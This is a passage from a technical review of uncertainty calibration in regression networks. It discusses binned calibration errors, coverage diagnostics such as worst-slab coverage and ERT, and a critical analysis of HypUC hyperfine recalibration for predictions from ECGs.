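For 36 bins and 5,000 cases, this is 4.8%, and Pernot found about 5% in simulations. The same perfectly calibrated model would have an ENCE of 2.5% with 10 bins and 8% with 100. An ENCE of 5% therefore means little unless we know the number of bins and cases, and we should compare models only with the same binning on test sets of the same size.

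The effect matters less when the miscalibration is large. If every stated standard deviation is 25% too large, the true relative gap is 0.25/1.25, or 20%. With 36 bins, nearly all deviate in the same direction, so the ENCE is also close to 20%. If the standard deviations are only 5% too large, the true gap is 4.8% but the ENCE is about 6%, barely above the value for a perfect model. The UCE and the ZMSE have the same problem because they also average absolute values.

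### Two ways to allow for chance

Pernot's first remedy is to calculate the ENCE for several numbers of bins, N, and plot it against √N. For a calibrated model, the points should lie on a straight line through the origin. We fit a line and check whether the confidence interval for its intercept includes zero. If the interval excludes zero, chance alone doesn't explain the ENCE.

Pernot tried this on two materials datasets with 2,040 and about 3,800 cases. Before recalibration, their ENCE was about 30% and 25%. After recalibration, the ENCE with 20 bins was between 12% and 13% for both, and the lines' values at N = 0 were about 6% and 7%, significantly above zero. For a set of molecular energies with an ENCE of about 5%, the value at N = 0 was about 2%, also significantly above zero.

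Extrapolation makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, but the analyst must choose which points to fit. The curves bend when there are few bins, and after leaving out that part, Pernot had only six points for the smaller materials dataset. All the points come from the same test cases, but a standard regression formula treats them as independent, so its confidence interval can be too narrow.

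The value at N = 0 can also understate a small error that all the bins share. In the example with 5,000 cases and standard deviations 5% too large, the true gap is 4.8%, but a line fitted near 36 bins gives about 2.8% at N = 0, and one fitted near 144 bins gives about 1.5%. The method is therefore better for detecting miscalibration than for estimating its size.

The other remedy is to simulate what the ENCE would be if the stated uncertainties were correct. We keep the stated standard deviations and multiply each by a random number with mean 0 and variance 1 to get an artificial error. We then calculate the ENCE of these errors, repeat the simulation about 10,000 times and take the average as the reference value. We check whether this reference lies inside a bootstrap confidence interval for the ENCE of the real errors.

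The difficulty is choosing the distribution of the random numbers. For Gaussian errors, Pernot found a reference of 0.56 √(N/M), which agrees with the formula above because 1/√π is about 0.564. For errors from a Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, the reference was about 0.004 + 0.78 √(N/M). With 36 bins and 5,000 cases, the references are 4.8% for the Gaussian and 7.0% for the Student's t.

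This difference can decide the result. For one materials dataset with 2,040 cases and 20 bins, the ENCE was 9.7%, with a confidence interval from 7.4% to 10.1%. The model fails against the Gaussian reference of 5.8%, which lies outside that interval, but passes against the t reference of 8.3%, which lies inside it. The z-scores were close to Gaussian, so failure is the more plausible result. But for most of the nine published datasets that Pernot examined, they were clearly not Gaussian. Pernot recommends simulating with both distributions and not using the ENCE as a pass-or-fail test if the references differ by more than their simulation error.

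Pernot also applied the extrapolation method to the ZMSE of all nine datasets, binned by stated uncertainty, and every dataset failed. Four of them had a mean squared z-score over all cases that was compatible with 1, so they would have passed the overall check even though their errors did not match the stated uncertainties within the bins.

### What a single factor does to local errors

Levi and colleagues used the ENCE to measure how much a single scaling factor per output helps a network that draws boxes around objects in photographs. The network describes each box with four numbers and predicts a standard deviation for each number. They trained it on general photographs, fitted the four factors on about 6,000 road scenes and tested them on about 1,500 others containing 37,000 objects. The factors were between 1.1 and 1.2.

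| | ENCE before | After one factor | After quantile recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 16.5% | 8.3% | 6.0% |
| Vertical position | 25.4% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| Width | 24.4% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| Height | 12.6% | 5.7% | 11.2% |

The factor halved the error for horizontal position and cut it by about four fifths for vertical position. It worked well because the network was overconfident at every level of stated uncertainty, so most bins needed a correction in the same direction. A factor helped much less in the model that was well calibrated for the quiet half and overconfident for the noisy half.

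The remaining 5% to 8% is probably not all chance. Even with 100 bins, 37,000 independent Gaussian errors would give an ENCE of only about 3%. But the objects are not independent, because each scene contains about 25 of them. Heavy tails would also raise the value.

The remaining error is not all local, either. For Gaussian outputs, quantile recalibration also scales every standard deviation by a single multiplier, so the last two columns differ only in that multiplier and in any shifts in the mean. A different global multiplier would therefore have reduced the ENCE for horizontal position from 8.3% to about 6%. The multiplier that maximizes the likelihood does not necessarily minimize the ENCE.

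A factor may also help less than it did in this experiment when a network is tested on the kind of data it was trained on. The road scenes differ from the training photographs, and that difference may cause some of the overconfidence.

### How uninformative uncertainties can pass

The ENCE detects random uncertainties that pass the checks over all cases. In Levi and colleagues' simulation with random standard deviations, the ENCE is about 84% if the predicted means are exact and the bins are narrow. Scaling these uncertainties by 0.19 makes them pass the z-score test, but the ENCE is still about 52%, because the errors are equally large in every bin while the stated uncertainties range from 0.19 to 1.9.

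A constant stated uncertainty is harder to detect because it can satisfy consistency. If a model's stated uncertainty is 2.24 for every case in the two-group example, the bins differ only by chance. With 36 bins and 5,000 cases, the ENCE is about 7%, slightly higher than for a perfect model with Gaussian errors because a mixture of quiet and noisy cases has heavier tails. The ENCE does not reveal that the mean squared z-score is 0.2 in the quiet half and 1.8 in the noisy half.

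For this reason, Levi and colleagues also report the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the stated uncertainties divided by their mean. It is zero if the uncertainty is constant, and multiplying every uncertainty by the same factor doesn't change it. They suggest that it should ideally be high, but that depends on how much the true noise varies. It was between 0.26 and 0.40 for the four box measurements, and 0.47 for the random uncertainties in the simulation. A value near zero is a warning that the ENCE can't show whether the model distinguishes easy cases from hard ones. To find out, we have to bin by something other than the stated uncertainty, such as the noise level of the recording.

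### Why a local correction needs different bins

A local correction often fits a separate scaling factor in each bin, so the mean squared z-score in every bin is exactly 1 on the cases used for fitting. Suppose the stated uncertainties were already correct and each bin holds 50 calibration cases. The correction lowers the ENCE on those cases from about 8%, which is due to chance, to nearly zero. On new test cases, also 50 per bin, it raises the ENCE from about 8% to about 11%, because each factor has a random error of about 10%.

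New cases solve only part of the problem if we sort them into the same bins. Suppose one bin contains predictions from 5.0 to 5.5 mmol/l, all with the same stated uncertainty. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 in the lower half of the bin and 0.5 in the upper half. The fitted factor gives every case a standard deviation of about 0.41, which matches the RMSE of the whole bin. The match will also hold for new cases in this bin, but the 90% intervals will cover about 98% of cases in the lower half and 82% in the upper half.

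A fair test therefore uses new cases and different bins. We can move the bin edges by half a bin width, use narrower bins if there are enough cases, and bin by variables that the correction did not use. A method that fits correction factors by predicted value should do well when we test it by predicted value, but this is no evidence that it is well calibrated for each age group or each level of stated uncertainty.

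### Searching for the worst group

Binning can find a problem only if someone thinks of the right variable. Chung, Char and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Pinball Loss*, instead look for the worst-calibrated group. They start from adversarial group calibration, which requires the quantiles to be right on average in every group of inputs with non-zero probability. In practice, they form random groups of test cases of a given size, measure the average gap between nominal and observed quantile levels in each group, and report the largest. They repeat this for a range of group sizes and plot the largest gap against size.

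The curve rises for small groups even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Such a model has an average gap of about 3 percentage points in a random group of 100 cases and about 10 points in a group of ten, and the gap in the worst of many groups will be larger. The curves are therefore useful mainly for comparing models on the same data. Chung and colleagues found that a method that estimates quantiles from neighbouring cases tended to have the lowest worst-group error on six of eight standard datasets.

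Checking random groups is also not a very good way to find real problem regions. In the two-group example, a random group of 100 cases will usually contain between 40 and 60 noisy ones, so its coverage will be close to the overall 90%. Searching every possible group would be no better, since we could always collect the misses into a group with zero coverage. A useful search has to define groups by their inputs and limit how complicated those definitions can be.

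Worst-slab coverage searches for the slab of the input space where coverage is lowest. A slab contains all the cases for which a weighted sum of the input features lies between two limits. If only age has a non-zero weight, the slab is an age range. The method tries many random sets of weights, finds the limits that give the lowest coverage for each set, and reports the lowest coverage it finds. Each slab must contain at least a certain share of the test cases.

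Because the method reports the lowest coverage among many slabs, it tends to select slabs whose measured coverage is low by chance. If true coverage is 90%, the estimate from a slab with 150 cases has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, and the lowest of thousands of such estimates can be several standard errors below 90%. Choosing the slab on half of the test cases and measuring its coverage on the other half would remove this bias, though it leaves fewer cases for each step.

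### Predicting where the intervals miss

In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) turn the search into a prediction problem. They label each test case a hit if the interval contains the true value and a miss otherwise, then train a classifier to estimate the probability of a hit from the inputs. If coverage is 90% for every input, no classifier can do better in the long run than always predicting 90%, so if one does better on cases it was not trained on, coverage must differ from 90% somewhere.

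Their measure is the excess risk of the target coverage (ERT), which is the loss from always answering 90% minus the classifier's loss. It comes in several versions, and they recommend one that uses only whether the classifier puts the coverage for a case above or below 90%:

$$\text{ERT}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i\,(Z_i-0.9).$$

Here Z_i is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and s_i is +1 if the classifier's estimate is above 90% and −1 if it is below. Braun and colleagues divide the test cases into, say, five parts and leave out one part at a time, as in cross-fitting, so that every case has a prediction from a classifier that was not trained on it.

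In the original two-group example, the fixed interval of ±3.85 has 99.99% coverage in the quiet half and 80.1% in the noisy half. A classifier that recognises noisy recordings would assign +1 to the quiet half and −1 to the noisy half. The ERT would be about 0.10, meaning that coverage is on average 10 percentage points away from 90%. A classifier that can't distinguish the halves would give an ERT of about zero. Apart from sampling error, the ERT can understate the average coverage gap but never overstate it. We can also split the ERT into a part for coverage that is too high and a part for coverage that is too low, here about 0.05 each.

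Braun and colleagues compared the ERT with older measures on simulated data with eight input features, only one of which affected the noise. One set of 90% intervals had the same width for every case, so its coverage was right on average but wrong for most inputs. They constructed the other set to have the correct coverage for every input. They obtained these results with 1,500 test cases.

| Measure | Equal-width intervals | Correct intervals |
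|---|---|---|
| True average coverage gap | 0.098 | 0 |
| Average coverage gap over clusters of similar inputs | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Worst-slab coverage | 0.740 | 0.790 |
| ERT | 0.091 | −0.005 |

Clustering did not reveal the problem because each cluster mixed cases with different values of the feature that mattered. Worst-slab coverage indicated a serious failure for both sets of intervals, and it still performed poorly on the correct intervals with 50,000 test cases. A measure that grouped cases by their true value also indicated a failure where there was none. Only the ERT distinguished the two sets correctly, and its value for the equal-width intervals was close to the true gap.

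Seven irrelevant features make this a hard test for clustering. In another example, with only one feature, dividing the inputs into groups worked well. If we know which variable matters, simple bins may be enough, and they are easier to explain.

The ERT depends on the quality of its classifier. Braun and colleagues compared several classifiers on eight real tabular datasets, measuring the ERT each one found as a share of the largest found by any of them. Clustering the inputs recovered 34% on average, while LightGBM, a fast method that combines many decision trees, recovered 69%. A pretrained network called TabICL did best at 73%, but it took 16 seconds per 1,000 cases on a graphics processor, compared with 2.4 seconds for LightGBM on an ordinary processor. Braun and colleagues recommend LightGBM as the default for tables. For images or text, they suggest running a classifier on the features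 that a neural network extracts, which would also be a natural choice for ECGs.

A high ERT is stronger evidence than a low one, because a low value may only mean that the classifier was too weak or had too few cases. For 90% intervals, the standard error of the ERT is about 0.3/√m, or 0.008 for 1,500 cases, so we couldn't distinguish an average gap of 1 percentage point from zero. The ERT also covers only one nominal level and treats a small miss the same as a large one.

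The trained classifier can also show where the problem is, because it estimates the coverage for each input. Braun and colleagues suggest reporting this estimate alongside the interval instead of changing the interval. If the classifier estimates 78% coverage for recordings like our patient's, the doctor would see the same interval of 3.96 to 5.24 mmol/l, but with a probability of 78% instead of 90%.

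## A separate correction for each narrow range of predictions

A network's intervals can be too narrow for high predictions and too wide for ordinary ones, so it makes sense to correct each range of predictions separately. Upadhyay and colleagues do this by fitting a scaling factor for each of many narrow bins of the predicted value. They call this hyperfine uncertainty calibration, and it is one part of HypUC, their framework for predicting medical quantities from ECGs.

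### Why rare values motivated the method

Most patients have potassium levels between 3.5 and 5.5 mmol/l, but dangerous levels lie outside that range. A global factor depends on the mean squared z-score over all patients, so it mostly reflects the common cases. Suppose the mean squared z-score is 1 for 98% of patients and 4 for the 2% with the highest predictions. The global factor is then √1.06, or 1.03, and even after this correction the 90% intervals for that 2% contain only 60% of the true values.

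HypUC tackles the problem first in training and then in recalibration. Its training loss for one case is

$$\lambda_1\,\frac{|y-\mu(x)|}{\rho(y)^{\lambda_2}}+\lambda_3\left(\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{\sigma^2(x)}+\log\sigma^2(x)\right),$$

where ρ(y) is the density of the training labels around y. Dividing by a power of the density makes errors on rare values count more. Upadhyay and colleagues used an exponent λ₂ of 0.5 for predicting survival and 0.1 for predicting how well the heart pumps. A label 100 times rarer than another therefore counted 10 times as much in the first task and 1.6 times as much in the second. The likelihood part, in the large brackets, had a weight of only 0.0001, against 1 for the absolute error. The predictions therefore came mostly from the weighted absolute error, while σ came entirely from the likelihood part.

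The recalibration has to sort patients by predicted value, because a new patient's true value is unknown. It can therefore help patients with rare predictions, but patients with rare true values often get common predictions. HypUC's potassium predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with the blood tests. If potassium has the mean and standard deviation of the Stockholm data and the predictions are right on average, a patient whose potassium is 6.5 will typically get a prediction of about 4.75. That patient falls in a bin of mostly people with ordinary potassium and gets the same scaling factor as they do.

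### Fitting the factors

The procedure has five steps:

1. Fit the global factor s on the calibration set, as Laves and colleagues do.
2. Take the range from the lowest to the highest true value in the calibration set and cut it into bins of equal width δ.
3. Put each calibration case into the bin that contains its predicted value.
4. In each bin, find the smallest factor η for which more than a fraction ξ of the cases have an error below ηsσ.
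5. For a new case, multiply the stated standard deviation by s and by the η of the bin that contains the prediction.

The fourth step is simpler than it looks. For each calibration case, we divide the size of the error by the stated standard deviation, which gives the z-score without its sign:

$$r_i=\frac{|y_i-\mu_i|}{\sigma_i}.$$

We sort the n ratios in the bin from smallest to largest. To capture more than a fraction ξ of the cases, ηs has to reach the ratio at position k:

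$$k=\lfloor \xi n\rfloor+1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \eta=\frac{r_{(k)}}{s}.$$

(Strictly, η must be very slightly larger, because the error has to be below ηsσ and not equal to it.)

Suppose δ is 0.1 mmol/l and the bin from 4.6 to 4.7 holds 20 calibration patients, whose five largest ratios are 1.7, 1.9, 2.1, 2.4 and 3.3. The global factor is 1.5 and ξ is 0.95. Covering more than 95% of 20 patients means covering all 20, so the largest ratio determines η, which is 3.3 / 1.5 = 2.2. Our patient, with a prediction of 4.6 and a stated standard deviation of 0.39, gets a corrected uncertainty of 2.2 × 1.5 × 0.39 = 1.29 mmol/l. The interval is therefore 4.6 ± 1.29, or 3.31 to 5.89 mmol/l.

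If one calibration patient's ratio, the largest, had been 2.5 instead of 3.3, the interval would have been a quarter narrower. A single ratio of 30, perhaps from a mislabelled blood test, would have widened it to ±11.7 mmol/l. With 100 patients in the bin, the 96th smallest ratio would set the factor, and the four above it could be arbitrarily large without changing it.

### The global factor cancels

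The corrected uncertainty of a new case is ηsσ. Since η is r₍ₖ₎/s, this equals

$$\frac{r_{(k)}}{s}\cdot s\cdot\sigma=r_{(k)}\,\sigma.$$

The global factor cancels out. In the example, a global factor of 1 would have given an η of 3.3 instead of 2.2, and our patient's corrected uncertainty would still have been 1.29 mmol/l. Upadhyay and colleagues present global and hyperfine calibration as successive steps, but the global step has no effect on the final uncertainty in any bin that contains at least one calibration case. Binned versions of conformal prediction set their intervals in almost the same way, from a ranked ratio in each bin.

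### The result is a half-width

The factor makes the interval μ ± ηsσ contain more than a fraction ξ of the calibration cases in its bin, so the corrected uncertainty is the half-width of an interval at level ξ. But Upadhyay and colleagues treat it as the standard deviation of a Gaussian when they calculate the entropy of a prediction.

With ξ at 0.95, a large bin, Gaussian errors and correct stated standard deviations, the method multiplies each σ by about 1.96. To turn the result back into a standard deviation, we have to divide by the matching Gaussian multiplier:

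$$\sigma_{\text{sd}}=\frac{\eta s\sigma}{\Phi^{-1}\big((1+\xi)/2\big)}.$$

For our patient, this gives a standard deviation of 1.29 / 1.96 = 0.66 mmol/l. If the half-width is mistakenly used as the standard deviation, a Gaussian 95% interval multiplies by 1.96 twice. In the large bin, that interval extends 3.84 true standard deviations each way and contains almost all outcomes. The mistake also raises the average negative log-likelihood by 0.30 and the entropy of every prediction by log 1.96, or 0.67.

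Setting ξ to 0.683 avoids the conversion. A Gaussian interval of one standard deviation either side of the mean contains 68.3% of the probability, so the half-width is already a standard deviation. But the interval then matches the observed errors only at that level, and intervals at 90% or 95% still depend on the Gaussian assumption. Upadhyay and colleagues do not report which ξ they used.

### The experiment on Mayo Clinic recordings

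The data came from the Mayo Clinic in the United States and covered more than 2.5 million patients and 8.9 million ECGs from 1980 to 2020. Upadhyay and colleagues trained networks to predict four targets: the patient's age, the time from the recording to death, blood potassium, and the ejection fraction, which is the share of blood in the heart's main chamber that each beat pumps out. The calibration sets, which were also the validation sets, ranged from about 100,000 ECGs for ejection fraction to 750,000 for age. The test sets had between 200,000 and 1.7 million.

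The baseline, which was not recalibrated, was a two-output Gaussian network of the kind von Bachmann and colleagues trained on the Stockholm data. Each cell below gives the baseline's number first and HypUC's second.

| Target | UCE | Coverage of "95%" intervals | Mean interval length | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 2.37 → 0.58 | 89% → 93% | 20.5 → 13.4 | 84.6 → 54.6 |
| Age | 13.32 → 1.06 | 88% → 92% | 17.6 → 11.3 | 136.3 → 74.9 |
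| Potassium | 1.83 → 0.41 | 89% → 94% | 5.1 → 3.1 | 0.23 → 0.20 |
| Ejection fraction | 10.56 → 1.68 | 89% → 91% | 35.1 → 26.2 | 165.8 → 133.3 |

The UCE fell by 76% to 92%, and coverage rose even though the intervals became shorter. We can compare UCE values only within a row because UCE is in squared units.

Recalibration cannot explain all of these large improvements. Multiplying the stated standard deviation doesn't change the prediction, so the whole fall in the mean squared error, shown in the last column, must come from the different training. More accurate predictions also allow shorter intervals and lower the UCE. For age, the squared error fell by 45%, which alone would have lowered the UCE from 13.32 to 7.3 if the stated variances had stayed wrong by the same proportion.

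The rest of the fall, from 7.3 to 1.06, could come from the global factor, the separate factors for each bin, or the new loss, which also changes how the network learns σ. Testing the trained HypUC network without correction, with the global factor alone, and with the hyperfine factors would help separate these effects. Upadhyay and colleagues report no such comparison. For potassium, accuracy changed little, so it can't explain most of the fall in UCE, but even there the table doesn't show how much came from the global factor and how much from the bins. The global factor is a serious candidate, since a single factor removed between half and four fifths of the ENCE in Levi and colleagues' object detector.

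The table also gives one number per method and target, with no spread over repeated training runs. The test sets are so large that sampling error hardly matters, but results can vary between training runs. When von Bachmann and colleagues trained a potassium network five times without a variance output, its mean squared error averaged 0.152 with a standard deviation of 0.026. The difference between 0.23 and 0.20 in the table is about as large as that standard deviation.

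The UCE is also a poor measure of what the method was meant to achieve, because it weights each bin by its share of the cases, so the rare high predictions have little influence on it. Upadhyay and colleagues also provide more relevant plots, which compare the predicted range with the range from the 2nd to the 98th percentile of the true values at each predicted value. HypUC's ranges follow the true ones more closely than the baseline's do. This is the right comparison for a correction by predicted value, but they give no numbers for the extremes.

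HypUC also classifies patients, using an ensemble of decision trees that takes the prediction and the corrected uncertainty as inputs. For high potassium, the area under the ROC curve (the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it) was 0.89, compared with 0.86 for the baseline. This is weak evidence for the hyperfine factors, because each factor depends only on the prediction, so the corrected uncertainty adds no information beyond the prediction and the original σ.

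No later work seems to have used the hyperfine step or tested it independently. Upadhyay and colleagues announced a clinical study of a high-potassium detector based on HypUC. Such a study could show whether the whole system helps doctors, but it would not isolate the effect of the bins either.

### Does the printed interval cover 95%?

Upadhyay and colleagues define their interval at level α as

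$$\mu\pm\frac{C^{-1}(\alpha)}{2}\,\sigma,$$

where C⁻¹ is the Gaussian quantile function. For α = 0.95 they take C⁻¹ to be 1.645 and give the length of the interval as 1.645σ, which means ±0.82σ. A central 95% interval needs ±1.96σ. If the errors are Gaussian and σ is their true standard deviation, the printed interval covers only 59% of cases.

Yet the table reports coverage of 91% to 94% for HypUC and 88% to 89% for the baseline. If the corrected uncertainties were much larger than standard deviations, as unconverted half-widths would be, that could explain HypUC's coverage but not its UCE for age, assuming the UCE is in squared years. For ±0.82σ to cover 92% of Gaussian age errors, σ would have to be about 2.1 times the true standard deviation. The stated variance would then be about 4.5 times the squared error, and the UCE would be about 260, not 1.06. This explanation also fails for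 the baseline, which has no hyperfine step.

Upadhyay and colleagues may have calculated coverage with a wider interval than the one they printed. The age results suggest this, because the intervals have a mean length of 11.3 years, or 5.65 years on either side, which is less than the mean absolute error of 6.70 years. If every interval were ±5.65 years and the errors were Gaussian with the reported mean squared error, coverage would be 49%.

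The widths vary between patients, and the errors need not be Gaussian, so 92% coverage is not strictly impossible. But it is hard to believe, because most errors would have to be almost large enough to fall outside their intervals. Given a mean squared error of 74.9, the 8% of errors outside their intervals can contribute at most √(0.08 × 74.9), or 2.45 years, to the mean absolute error. The other 92% must contribute at least 4.25 years. Their errors would then add up to at least three quarters of the combined half-widths of their intervals, compared with about 39% for Gaussian errors.

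For potassium, the discrepancy goes the other way. HypUC's intervals extend 1.55 mmol/l either side on average, nearly five times the mean absolute error of 0.32. Intervals all that wide would contain more than 99.9% of Gaussian errors, but the reported coverage is 94%. The baseline's intervals extend 2.55 mmol/l. If those were all the same width, a mean squared error of 0.23 would mean that at most 3.5% of cases fell outside them, whatever the shape of the errors, but the reported share is 11%. The networks learned from standardised targets, so the lengths may be in standard deviations of potassium instead of mmol/l. With the Stockholm standard deviation of 0.50, that would give HypUC about 92% coverage, close to the reported 94%, but it would give the baseline about 99%, well above the reported 89%.

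So the coverage and the lengths probably don't describe the same intervals. We can't tell from the table how wide HypUC's intervals have to be to contain 92% of patients' ages.

The likelihoods are another reason for doubt. If a model gives every prediction the same standard deviation, equal to its root-mean-square error, its average Gaussian negative log-likelihood is ½ log(2πe × MSE). With HypUC's predictions, this would be 3.42 for survival (HypUC's reported value is 3.45), 3.58 for age (3.70), 0.61 for potassium (3.12) and 3.87 for ejection fraction (4.28). The constant would therefore have done better on every target, assuming the reported values use the usual formula and the original units. Upadhyay and colleagues leave the factor of ½ out of their training loss, and if they did the same here, HypUC would have done better on every target except potassium.

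### Bins with few cases

If a new case comes from the same source as the n calibration cases in its bin, its ratio is equally likely to take any position among theirs. The chance that its ratio is below the k-th smallest of theirs is therefore k/(n + 1), which is the average coverage of the corrected interval. The table shows this coverage for ξ = 0.95. The last column gives the range that contains 90% of the fitted multipliers ηs when the errors are Gaussian and the stated standard deviations are correct, in which case the ideal multiplier is 1.96.

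| Calibration cases in the bin | Ratio that sets the factor | Average coverage | Range of fitted multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the only one | 50% | 0.06 to 1.96 |
| 5 | the largest | 83% | 0.75 to 2.57 |
| 20 | the largest | 95% | 1.48 to 3.02 |
| 100 | the 96th | 95% | 1.70 to 2.33 |
| 1,000 | the 951st | 95% | 1.87 to 2.06 |

In a bin with one calibration case, the multiplier depends on whether that patient's error happened to be large or small. If the error was 0.01 mmol/l, the next patient with the same stated uncertainty gets an interval of ±0.01. With 20 cases, coverage is right on average, but the multipliers will differ by a factor of 1.5 or more in roughly one in five pairs of neighbouring bins, even if the noise is identical. With 21 cases, the second-largest ratio sets the multiplier, and average coverage drops from 95% to 91%. These problems don't show up on the calibration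 set, because the intervals in every non-empty bin cover more than 95% of its cases by construction.

Bins with no calibration cases have no factor, and Upadhyay and colleagues do not say what to do with them. Many bins are likely to be empty, because the bins span the range of the true values and predictions usually vary less than true values do. If the true values run from 2 to 9 mmol/l and the calibration predictions only from 3 to 6, more than half of the bins are empty. A new patient with a prediction of 6.2 would fall into an empty bin, and a prediction outside the range of the true values would have no bin.

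Multiplying sσ by 1.96 in empty bins would at least put all patients on the same scale. The obvious default, η = 1, leaves sσ unchanged, which is a standard deviation. With ξ = 0.95, the other bins give half-widths about twice as large relative to the errors, so patients with the most unusual predictions would get intervals that are far too narrow. The global factor matters only in empty bins.

### Choosing the bin width

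Upadhyay and colleagues require only that δ be much smaller than the range of the true values and do not report the widths they used. A rough calculation for potassium shows how much this choice matters. Their calibration set had about 400,000 ECGs. Suppose the predictions follow a Gaussian with mean 4.0 and standard deviation 0.28, which is about the spread a correlation of 0.55 implies if predictions are right on average.

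| Centre of the bin | Cases if δ = 0.01 mmol/l | Cases if δ = 0.1 mmol/l |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 5,700 | 57,000 |
| 5.0 | 10 | 100 |
| 5.2 | 0 or 1 | 6 |

The true tails are probably heavier than this, so the high bins may hold more cases. Still, the correction factors are very precise for ordinary predictions and least reliable for the rare ones that motivated the method. Widening all the bins helps in the tails, but each bin then mixes patients with different error sizes. Bins that are narrow in the middle and wide in the tails would suit the data better than equal-width bins.

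Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*, face a similar choice in a different problem. They correct point predictions and construct confidence intervals for the average outcome among cases with the same corrected prediction, not for the individual outcome. They note that an earlier method based on bins needs careful tuning to avoid inflated intervals. One of their own methods uses isotonic regression to form the bins. It merges neighbouring cases wherever their average outcomes would otherwise fall as the prediction rises, so the user doesn't have to set a bin width.

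This works for averages because outcomes should rise with a good prediction, but error sizes don't have to. In the Stockholm data, errors in the potassium predictions grew towards both extremes, so a fit that forces the error size to rise with the prediction could be wrong at the low end.

### Jumps between bins

The factor is constant within a bin and can change abruptly at its edge. Two patients on either side of an edge might have predictions of 4.699 and 4.701 mmol/l and the same stated standard deviation of 0.39. If the multiplier ηs is 3.3 in the first bin and 2.0 in the second, the first patient's interval ends at 5.99 and the second's at 5.48. A doctor who orders a blood test whenever the interval reaches 5.5 would test only the first patient, even though the second's predicted potassium is slightly higher. Repeating the ECG might move a patient across the edge.

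Some of the jump may be real if error sizes change quickly with the prediction. In narrow bins with few cases, most of it will be due to chance.

### Equal predictions with different noise

Even with unlimited calibration data and very narrow bins, the method can only make coverage correct on average across inputs with the same predicted value. Binned checks have the same limit. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of optical pulse signals, describes them as "still not perfectly local".

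In the original two-group example, if noisy cases are equally common at every predicted value, hyperfine factors with ξ at 0.9 give intervals of about ±3.85 in every large bin, so coverage in the noisy half stays at 80%. If the model had stated different uncertainties for the two halves, each bin's factor would have kept the ratio between them, even if that ratio was wrong.

Age could cause this in practice. Von Bachmann and colleagues found that their potassium errors increased with the patient's age, largely because potassium varies more among older patients. They found no such difference between men and women. A 30-year-old and an 85-year-old with the same predicted potassium level share a scaling factor, so their intervals can both have the right width only if the network's σ already reflects the difference.

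### What dropping uncertain cases tests

Upadhyay and colleagues also use the corrected uncertainty to decide which predictions a human expert should check. They calculate the entropy of the predicted Gaussian,

$$H=\log\!\big(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi e}\big),$$

and flag a case if H exceeds a threshold, such as the 90th percentile of the entropies in the calibration set. As they lowered the threshold and removed more test cases, the mean absolute error of the remaining cases fell. They present this as evidence that the calibrated uncertainties work.

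The drop in error after filtering by entropy is evidence that the uncertainties rank the cases usefully, but it doesn't test calibration. The entropy depends only on σ and rises with it, so the filter removes the cases with the largest σ. Multiplying every σ by ten would make the intervals ten times as wide, but the threshold would rise with the entropies, so the filter would remove the same cases and the error would fall by the same amount. For the same reason, using half-widths instead of standard deviations does no harm here, as long as every bin uses the same ξ and has enough cases.

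Poorly calibrated uncertainties can still help identify the less accurate predictions. When von Bachmann and colleagues removed the Stockholm networks' most uncertain potassium predictions, the mean absolute error of the rest fell steadily, even though they judged the same uncertainties to be poorly calibrated. Conversely, a model that states the same, correct average uncertainty for everybody can pass the z-score test, but the filter can't use that uncertainty to choose which predictions to remove.

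Hyperfine factors differ between bins, so they can change the ranking, which could make the filter better or worse. Comparing the error curves before and after the hyperfine step would show which, but Upadhyay and colleagues give only the curves after it. The filter may also lower the average error by setting aside many of the extreme predictions, where errors tend to be largest. Sending those patients for a blood test may well be the right decision, but it doesn't show whether the intervals for the remaining patients contain the true value as often as they should.

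## Other ways to let the correction vary

Hyperfine recalibration makes the scaling factor depend on the predicted value. The correction could instead depend on the stated uncertainty, the whole predicted distribution, the input, or features that the network computes from the input. Each choice corrects a different kind of local error. But the more finely a method divides the calibration cases, the fewer it has for each correction.

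### Scaling by stated uncertainty

Frenkel and Goldberger (2023), in *Calibration of A Regression Network Based on the Predictive Variance*, make the factor a function of the stated variance. Their method, binwise variance scaling, has three steps:

1. Sort the calibration cases by stated standard deviation and cut the list into bins with equal numbers of cases.
2. In each bin, set the factor to the square root of the mean squared z-score.
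3. Multiply a new case's stated standard deviation by the factor of the bin it falls into.

With only one bin, bin-wise scaling is the ordinary scaling factor. *Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty* (Pernot, 2023) reports that the method beat a single factor on medical images on both the ENCE and the UCE, and that Frenkel and Goldberger used 15 bins without justifying the number. (Pernot's printed formula gives the inverse of the right factor, but the results show that the calculations were correct.) Nizhar, Frenkel and Goldberger (2026) got the best results in *Clinical Measurements with Calibrated Instance-Dependent Confidence Interval* by scaling a Gaussian network's variance with a conformal method.

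Binwise scaling can correct errors that a single factor can't. For example, if the model predicts standard deviations of 1 for the quiet half and 1.5 for the noisy half, when the true values are 1 and 3, binwise scaling fits factors of 1 and 2, which corrects both. But if the model predicts 2.24 for every case, binwise scaling can't separate the two halves because all cases have the same predicted uncertainty.

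Scaling each bin by its own factor also can't make random uncertainties informative. If the stated uncertainties are unrelated to the errors, every narrow bin has the same typical error, so the factors give every prediction nearly the same standard deviation. This is still better than using a single factor, which leaves the uncertainties random.

Binning can also reverse the order of two cases by uncertainty. Suppose a network's predicted uncertainty is 0.39 mmol/l for one patient and 0.40 for another, with a bin edge in between. If the correction factor is 2.0 in the lower bin and 1.5 in the upper, the corrected values are 0.78 and 0.60, so the patient with the higher predicted uncertainty gets the narrower interval.

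### A rising curve instead of bins

Busk, Jørgensen and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrated Uncertainty for Molecular Property Prediction*, avoid such reversals with isotonic regression. On the calibration set, they find the non-decreasing function of the stated variance that best fits the squared errors:

$$\min_{f\ \text{non-decreasing}}\ \sum_i\Big(f(\sigma_i^2)-(y_i-\mu_i)^2\Big)^2.$$

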